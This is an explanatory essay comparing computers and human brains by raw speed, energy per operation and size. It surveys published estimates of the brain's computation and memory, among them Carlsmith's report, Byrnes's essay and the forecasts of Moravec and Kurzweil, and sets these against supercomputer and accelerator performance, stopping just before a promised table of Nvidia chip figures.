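# Will hardware limits on AI be overcome soon? Computers and brains compared by speed, energy and size

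## What does it mean for a computer to match a brain?

People have compared computers with the human brain since the first electronic computers ran in the 1940s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the comparison to assess hardware. The brain supports human intelligence with a certain speed, power draw and size, which gives a rough idea of what a computer might need to do the same.

Some people who use this yardstick conclude that hardware is a secondary limit on AI, one that chips have already overcome or soon will. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued a strong version of this view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimated a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once programmers knew the right algorithm and had refined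 it for a few years. In June 2024 he corrected parts of his argument but kept the 75% estimate.

Others reply that the real bottleneck is how much work a machine does per watt of power and per litre of space. The 2023 paper *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls an AI far beyond human intelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* makes the milder argument that the brain already works close to the physical limits on energy per operation, so chips that catch up with it will have little room left to improve.

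Byrnes asks whether a cheap machine does enough operations to match a brain, while Cannell asks how much energy each operation takes. A computer can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so their positions conflict less than they seem to.

### Neurons and transistors

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when the combined input is strong enough, fires, sending a brief electrical impulse down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving impulse releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength and change with experience, and neuroscientists widely believe these changes are the basis of learning and memory. A synapse therefore stores information and takes part in the calculation in the same place.

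The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample is consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women found 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group ran that later study, still defended the 86 billion figure in a reply to Goriely, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with hardware, because the highest and lowest figures differ by less than a factor of two.

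The number of synapses is much less certain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) maps a cubic millimetre of cortex and reports about 150 million synapses in it. At that density, a whole brain would hold about 2 × 10¹⁴, near the lower end of the range. But this estimate is based on only one sample, which surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy.

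The human brain takes up about 1.3 litres and runs on about 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a review of ways to link brains with computers, gives a range of 15 to 25 watts.

The computer's basic part is the transistor, an electrical switch. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that do arithmetic on numbers written as bits (zeros and ones). These circuits make up the processor. The numbers are mostly stored in a separate memory, and the processor has to fetch them before using them.

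AI runs mainly on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of artificial neural networks. These are usually graphics processors, or GPUs. Neural networks consist largely of weights, stored numbers that each set the strength of one connection, roughly as a synapse does. Running a network means multiplying signals by weights and adding up the results. A FLOP is one such multiplication or addition on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The usual counterpart of a FLOP in the brain is the synaptic event, one impulse arriving at one synapse.

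Fetching the weights is a large part of a computer's work in running a neural network, and a brain doesn't have to do it. The H100, an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 50 megabytes of shared fast memory on the processor chip and 80 gigabytes in separate memory chips beside it. A network of 10 billion weights, at eight bits each, takes 10 gigabytes, so the computer has to move nearly all of it to the processor each time the network runs.

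Precision, the number of bits used for each weight, also affects the count. A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a figure in operations per second means little unless the precision is given. Liqun Luo, a Stanford neurobiologist, notes in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) that most quantities in the nervous system are accurate to one part in 100 at best, whereas a 32-bit number can represent 4.2 billion values. Low-precision arithmetic is therefore the fairer match for a brain. Neurons can recover some accuracy by pooling inputs, because the average of 100 independent inputs, each accurate to one part in 100, is accurate to about one part in 1,000.

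Neurons are also slow. They fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and Luo estimates that this makes the brain's basic operations ten million times slower than those of a personal computer. The brain compensates by performing an enormous number of operations at once. A neuron has on the order of 1,000 inputs and as many outputs, while a transistor has three terminals.

### Three kinds of parity

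"Matching the brain" can mean at least three things:

- **Raw speed parity:** a computer, of whatever size and power, does as many operations per second as a brain is estimated to do.
- **Energy parity:** a computer does as much per joule as a brain. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as doing as many operations per second for each watt.
- **Size parity:** a computer does as much per litre as a brain, counting the memory it needs.

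A computer could match a brain in speed but need far more power and space. Suppose that a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that someone builds a machine that is twice as fast but fills a few cabinets and draws 20 kilowatts.

| | Brain | One machine | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Power | 20 W | 20,000 W | 200,000 W |
| Volume, with memory | 1.3 litres | 2,600 litres | 26,000 litres |
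| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Operations per second per litre | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹¹ | 7.7 × 10¹¹ |

The single machine has twice the brain's raw speed, but it misses energy parity by a factor of 500 and size parity by a factor of 1,000. Adding nine more machines raises the lead in speed to twentyfold but doesn't change the other two gaps, because power and volume grow in proportion to the work. Money can therefore buy raw speed parity at any time, but narrowing the other two gaps requires a better machine.

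In 2011, Fischetti's short Scientific American piece *Computers versus Brains* credited Japan's K supercomputer with four times the brain's speed and ten times its storage. But K also drew as much electricity as 10,000 homes.

Every such verdict depends on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, and published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the brain in the example did only 10¹³ operations per second, the single machine would be 200 times faster than the brain and would miss energy parity by a factor of only five. At 10¹⁷, the machine would fail all three tests. A tenfold change in the estimate shifts all three results tenfold in the same direction, so it would be inconsistent to use a low estimate to show that computers are fast enough and a high one to show that they are wasteful.

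### Where the machine ends

The result also depends on what one counts as part of each machine. An accelerator needs a host computer, a power supply and cooling, and a company that serves the public keeps spare machines running for busy hours. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The accelerators used 0.14 of that and the host processors and their memory 0.06, while idle machines and data centre overhead, such as cooling, added about 0.02 each. A narrower method, which left out much of this and looked only at well-used machines, gave 0.10 watt-hours, lower by a factor of 2.4.

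The choice of what to count makes a bigger difference on the human side. The brain's 20 watts exclude the heart and gut, which supply it with blood and fuel. The whole body runs on about 100 watts, and Olin-Ammentorp uses that figure to estimate the energy needed for learning, because the whole body may take part in gathering information. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), active thought raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or one watt. An hour of hard thinking therefore uses about 1 watt-hour if we count only the extra energy, 20 if we count the whole brain, and 100 if we count the whole body.

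The one-watt figure is the hardest to defend as a general measure, because a brain cannot do the extra work without the upkeep. Olin-Ammentorp therefore counts all 20 watts toward whatever task a person is doing, even though the brain is also handling sight, hearing and the regulation of the body. By the same rule, a comparison that includes the resting brain should include idle servers. There is also reason to include the heart and lungs if a data centre's cooling is counted. Comparing a 20-watt brain with an accelerator alone understates the computer's energy use by a factor of about 1.7, based on Google's numbers.

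A comparison by volume depends even more on how much of the machine we count. The silicon of a large processor takes up less than a cubic centimetre, far less than a brain, but the server around it fills many litres.

A comparison also depends on the period it covers. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered criticism of AI's electricity use by saying that it also takes a lot of energy "to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He has a fair point about what to count. If the energy used by an AI model includes its training, the energy behind an adult's work should include growing up, and 25 years at 100 watts come to about 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp equates that with the energy for training a model of 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each person has to learn afresh, but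 copies of a trained model can serve any number of users, so the share of training energy to count toward each answer depends on how many answers the model gives.

### Von Neumann's comparison

John von Neumann, who pioneered the design most computers still follow, with memory separate from the processor, made the classic comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*. He left the book unfinished at his death, and Yale University Press published it in 1958. He compared the neuron with the vacuum tube and the transistor, the switching parts of the computers of his day.

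| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | about 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | artificial, 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per part | about 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | natural, 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | about 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | natural, 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

Von Neumann had to choose what to measure for some of these entries. For speed, he used the time a neuron needs before it can respond normally again, which is longer than the roughly 10⁻⁴ seconds a signal takes to cross a synapse. For volume, he divided a one-litre brain among 10 billion neurons. For transistors, he used the space that a few thousand of them occupied in a real machine, because he thought packing density was a better measure than the size of a single component. His power figures are more heavily rounded than they appear, since the transistor gives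 a ratio of 10⁸ and the tube nearly 10¹⁰. Even so, his figure for the neuron is within a factor of five of a modern estimate, which divides 20 watts among 86 billion neurons to get about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts each.

Von Neumann then divided the brain's advantage in size and power by its disadvantage in speed. For the same volume or power, natural parts could perform about 10⁴ times as many actions in a given time as artificial ones. In present terms, the computers of the 1950s fell short of both energy parity and size parity by a factor of about 10⁴. The gap may have been wider, because he suspected that synapses were a better unit to count than neurons, which would multiply the number of active parts in the brain by 10 to 100.

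From these ratios he concluded that an efficient brain would be highly parallel, because parts that are small and slow and use little energy are best used in very large numbers at once. He expected a machine with faster, larger parts that use more energy to have fewer of them and to do things one after another. Modern accelerators do not fit this second expectation, since their speed comes from thousands of arithmetic units working side by side.

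Von Neumann also warned that his figure of 10⁴ was too simple, because parallel and serial work are not freely interchangeable. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so they cannot run at the same time however many parts the machine has. When a machine does parallel work serially, it must store each intermediate result until a later step needs it. He therefore expected artificial machines to need systematically more memory than brains for the same job.

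Long serial calculations also require high precision. If each of 425 successive operations enlarges an error by 5%, the error grows a billionfold. This helps explain why computers of the time carried 12 decimal digits for problems whose data were accurate to three or four.

Memory was the aspect of the brain that von Neumann knew least about. He assumed that each of 10 billion neurons takes in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that nothing is ever truly forgotten, which gave him a total of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. Olin-Ammentorp instead multiplies the number of synapses by the 4.7 bits that the varying strength of each could encode. His total is 59 to 590 terabytes, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, at least 50,000 times less than von Neumann's.

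## How much computing does a human brain do?

Nobody can measure the brain's computing directly. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons at once, and they cannot record or stimulate every synapse of even one neuron, so they cannot check what a neuron does with its inputs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even so, by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

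Better instruments might not be enough to settle how much computing a brain does. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but no useful description of how the chip processes information.

Anyone who wants a number therefore has to estimate it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts.

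Carlsmith explains what his estimates mean by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge and can study only one existing bridge, made of steel. That person might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would do. Carlsmith's figures are likewise amounts of computing that would probably be enough. The brain may have no true speed in FLOP/s, and a more efficient program might need less than he estimates. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

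### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. It estimates the cost of imitating the signals between neurons closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The core of it is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × impulses per second at each synapse × FLOP per synaptic event

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Impulses per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
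| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith uses a low average firing rate mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, and many older estimates used an average of about 100. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 impulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He put the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16. Recordings may show higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10, the top of the range would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

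The low figure of one FLOP per event covers a single addition: when an impulse arrives, the program adds the strength of that synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. In a real neuron, the effect also builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and the timing can change whether the neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 FLOP for this in 2010. The high figure of 100 includes his estimate and an allowance for other details.

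The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, while an average synapse receives an impulse once a second or less. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple threshold rule common in artificial networks needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s at 100 updates a second. A more realistic model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in all. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in all. Carlsmith considers that more detail than a computer would need to match the brain's abilities.

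For learning, he again allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. His upper limits for synapses, firing and learning are therefore roughly the same, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He says his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent", because he started from one FLOP per event and then looked at what a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover.

The estimate depends heavily on counting no computation for a synapse while no impulse arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Shorter time steps would require more, and some neurons are very precise, such as those in an owl's hearing system, which respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith regards the wasted computation at idle synapses as an engineering problem that better hardware could solve.

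After weighing all his methods, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. This leaves a substantial chance that the requirement lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method estimates the whole brain's computing from a part whose job a program can already do, at least roughly. It divides the program's FLOP/s by that part's share of the brain.

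Carlsmith's summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), applies this to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed.

Carlsmith then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does this kind of work and how much more computing the network would need to see as well as a person. In his middle case, he assumes that 1% of the visual cortex does it, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and that human-level performance takes 100 times the FLOP/s. That gives 10¹² FLOP/s for this fraction of the brain, or 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ for all of it. His other guesses give figures from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ for the whole brain.

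He calls these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in prediction, movement and learning, so nobody knows what share of it to compare with an image classifier. He takes the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, differ even more, although it should suit the method better because neuroscientists know its inputs, its outputs and broadly what it does. Hans Moravec, known for early forecasts of when computers would match the brain, assumed that the retina detects edges and movement and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling that up by mass, number of neurons or other measures gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's actual output signals would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, which scales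 up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

Moravec's figure is probably too low, because the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. The newer figures may be too high, because researchers have not shown that networks of that size are necessary. Estimates for the retina, one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system, differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so scaling them up cannot narrow the range for the whole brain.

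### The physical ceiling

The limit method relies on the Landauer limit, the least heat that physics allows a computer to release when it erases one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts would cover about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Arithmetic on ordinary chips erases bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased only one bit, or about 10²¹ if the numbers are eight bits long. Present designs for multiplier circuits erase many more bits per operation, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

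This does not strictly cap what a computer would need, because a machine could in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, and the brain might do so. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these limits, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't. His threshold of 10²¹ is close to these limits.

The ceiling also doesn't show how much computing the brain actually does. Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an axon uses energy all along its length just to carry an impulse. Moving a bit erases no information, so this energy use isn't evidence of computation.

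### Counting messages

The communication method estimates how much the brain computes from how fast it moves information. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Katja Grace, 2015) presents an estimate of this kind from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The estimate is based on a test for supercomputers in which the machine builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and then searches it. The score is the number of edges the machine follows per second.

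The brain is a network of neurons, so Grace counts each impulse that crosses a synapse as one edge followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 impulses per second at each synapse, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ edges per second. The Sequoia supercomputer then held the record for a computer, at 2.3 × 10¹³. On this measure, the brain was roughly one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

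To convert edges per second into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures on eight leading supercomputers, which did about 500 to 600 FLOP for each edge they could follow. At that ratio, the brain would do 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' count of edges is the same as the mechanistic method's count of synaptic events, so its result is not independent support for a high estimate. The result is higher mainly because AI Impacts multiplies by 500 to 600, while Carlsmith multiplies by 1 to 100. The larger multiplier comes from the balance between arithmetic and communication in a handful of supercomputers, and nobody has shown that the brain has the same balance.

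Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, used the same general idea to reach a much lower figure. He loosely estimated that the brain can move information no better than a V100, an accelerator that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If communication capacity is a fair guide to computing, the brain might do no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

### The case for a lower figure

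Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method but lowers its numbers. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because he thinks the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that assumes every neuron has the thousands of synapses found on the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. The piece of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped also supports the lower end, at about 2 × 10¹⁴. He thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike per second, and that one FLOP per event is enough. These numbers give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

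He then argues that even this is too much, because imitating neurons is a wasteful way to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator's chip as it multiplies them would take the laptop orders of magnitude more work to get the same answer.

Imitating a machine exactly can take far more computing than imitating it roughly. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that copied the console less exactly.

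Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the V100. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who did not understand it might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do.

The brain may contain comparable redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that tracked those variables could avoid simulating most of the individual cells. Carlsmith says he would look into this first if he had more time. Overall, he finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

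Byrnes would divide the count by perhaps 100 because simulation wastes computation, though he says he offers no justification for that number. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough, and that card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The examples make it plausible that imitating neurons wastes computation, but they cannot show how much. People can replace a calculator chip with something simpler because they know what it is for, but they don't know what most brain circuits are for. Byrnes's estimate assumes that researchers have the right algorithm. He thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with much more computation.

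A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a more practical objection. An RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, which uses every number in a large table at each step. Synaptic events are sparse, since few of the possible connections exist and few of those are active at any moment. The commenter estimated that a brain model stored as dense tables would have about 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, and would have to process them all 100 times a second. That takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. His estimate therefore requires an algorithm that can do the task and also run efficiently on the chip.

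### The case for a higher figure

Dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs, can combine those inputs in complicated ways and produce impulses of their own. In one set of measurements in live animals, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as cell bodies. The one-FLOP estimate treats dendrites as simple wires leading to the cell body.

In a 2020 study that Carlsmith discusses, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to find out how complicated this makes a neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network of seven layers with 128 channels in each. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

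The seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed such a network, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

There are good reasons not to take this as the likely requirement. The researchers described the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might work as well. They were also predicting the exact voltage and impulses of a simulated cell, and a computer may not need such precision to do the brain's tasks. Finally, a system can be hard to predict without doing equally difficult useful work, as with a hurricane, which forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict.

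Simpler models have also done well. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to reproduce 94% of the variation in a detailed model neuron's output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, gave a general reason to expect that processing in dendrites adds only a modest amount of computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and determining whether the neuron fires takes perhaps 10 more. If ten dendritic branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before passing on the result, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more of these threshold steps than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

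Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. Both models it compares add up all their inputs at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts computation only for impulses that arrive, which are rare. If a program had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron every millisecond, the computation needed could rise by that factor after all. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

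Chemical signals are another possible source of hidden computing. Besides the chemicals that cross a synapse, neurons release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and change how whole groups of neurons respond. They clearly affect behaviour, but slowly and imprecisely. One estimate is that a nerve ending fires about 400 times for each packet of neuropeptides it releases. Because these releases are so rare and each reaches many cells at once, including them in a program should take little computing.

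The same reasoning applies, with less certainty, to glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In zebrafish, one type of glial cell tracks whether the animal's efforts are failing and triggers a change of behaviour. But the human brain has only about as many glia as neurons, so even if each took as much computing to imitate as a neuron, including them would at most double the total computing needed. Glia also use far less energy than neurons, about 3% as much per cell by one estimate.

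Estimates of the computing needed to copy a brain in physical detail go much higher. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. A copy of a particular person's brain might need some of that detail, but a machine that only has to do the same tasks might not, so these very high totals are a poor guide to how much computing such a machine would need.

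### How much does a brain store?

Memory estimates differ for another reason: some people count what the brain could hold and others count what it has learned.

The larger figures come from synapses. The range of 59 to 590 terabytes given earlier assumes 4.7 bits per synapse, the minimum that Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015. This is equivalent to about 26 distinguishable strengths. Estimates from other studies that Carlsmith cites are lower, at about one bit per synapse or even a quarter of a bit. At a quarter of a bit, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold only about 3 terabytes.

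Byrnes originally argued that an adult has learned less than 100 billion bits, or about 10 gigabytes. He started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and guessed that it would compress to 100 gigabytes. He also guessed that it holds 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary and everything else people write about, so a person would hold about one gigabyte of such knowledge. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that someone would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years to reach 10 gigabytes, which struck him as rather a lot.

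The factor of 100 is the weak step. One commenter objected that it nearly assumes the conclusion, because the dispute is about how much storage human-level ability requires.

In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte limit after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. One such person, Kim Peek, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. These might take up 3 gigabytes as compressed text, but Peek also memorised material such as phone books, which compresses less well. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits.

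His other correction explains much of the remaining gap. He had not clearly distinguished useful stored information from storage capacity. A large network trained on a single word has enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. He now thinks spare capacity may still be essential for learning, because it lets a brain keep faint traces of a vast number of possible ideas about the world until evidence favours one of them. Similarly, engineers find that training a large artificial network and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start.

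The brain also has to store the same thing many times. Synapses both store information and do the calculating, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each handle a different part of the view, and each probably has to learn to detect edges separately. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it across the whole image.

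The memory a computer needs therefore depends on how closely it copies the brain. A machine with a separate weight for each synapse would need tens or hundreds of terabytes. One that stored only the learned content might need 100 gigabytes or less, but it would have to fetch the same data repeatedly. At the RTX 4090's rate of 1,000 gigabytes a second, it could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, or 100 gigabytes ten times a second.

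The new limit also exceeds the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes still kept his 75% estimate, because he had already allowed for errors of this size and because people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment. But his case for a single gaming PC now depends more on the true amount being well below his limit, or on software that leaves most of the information in slower memory.

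| Estimate | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, computing | at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Programmers know the brain's algorithm and need not imitate neurons |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, and idle synapses cost nothing |
| Carlsmith, overall judgement | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably enough | The right software exists, with enough memory to run it |
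| Grace, converted to FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | The brain balances arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | Every neuron needs its own seven-layer network |
| Storage capacity of synapses | 59 to 590 terabytes | 4.7 bits in each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
| Byrnes, learned information | under 100 gigabytes (at first 10) | A person's knowledge compresses as well as a language model's |

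## Have computers already matched the brain in raw speed?

Raw speed here means the total number of operations a computer or brain does each second, not how quickly it finishes each step, and so a whole answer. A thousand clerks with pocket calculators do far more sums an hour than one clerk, but each sum takes just as long.

### The forecasts

Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed a hundredfold over about 25 years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers then had machines that did about 10⁶. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought these were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³.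 In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach this last figure in the 2020s. He checked the figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the match is weak support for his figure.

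In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His rate per connection is at least 200 times the average firing rates that Carlsmith uses, so the result is high for a method that counts one calculation per event. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010 and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection.

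The fastest supercomputer passed 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2013, three years after Kurzweil's date. The RTX 4090 gaming card is a fair test of the forecasts for a cheap machine. It cost about $1,600 when it launched in 2022, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists it at 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 6.6 × 10¹⁴ on 8-bit numbers. Moravec's forecast came true on time if 8-bit operations count, and nearly did if only 32-bit operations count. Kurzweil's forecast for the cheap machine was too optimistic by a factor of at least 30.

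### One chip, one rack, one site

In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first supercomputer to reach exascale, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, on the standard test. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, also puts the brain at 10¹⁸, which would make the two equal. When a reader asked how anyone had measured this, the author, Advait Madhavan, replied that published estimates run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. He had used the highest. By the lowest estimate, supercomputers had passed the brain in 2008.

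By November 2026 there were five exascale supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Those results are for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. AI accelerators mainly use shorter ones. The table gives the operations per second of one leading Nvidia accelerator in each generation. Nvidia publishes the figures for Rubin, the newest chip, and the 4-bit speed of the B200 follows from a lecture by the company's chief scientist, William Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. The other figures come from Epoch AI's database.

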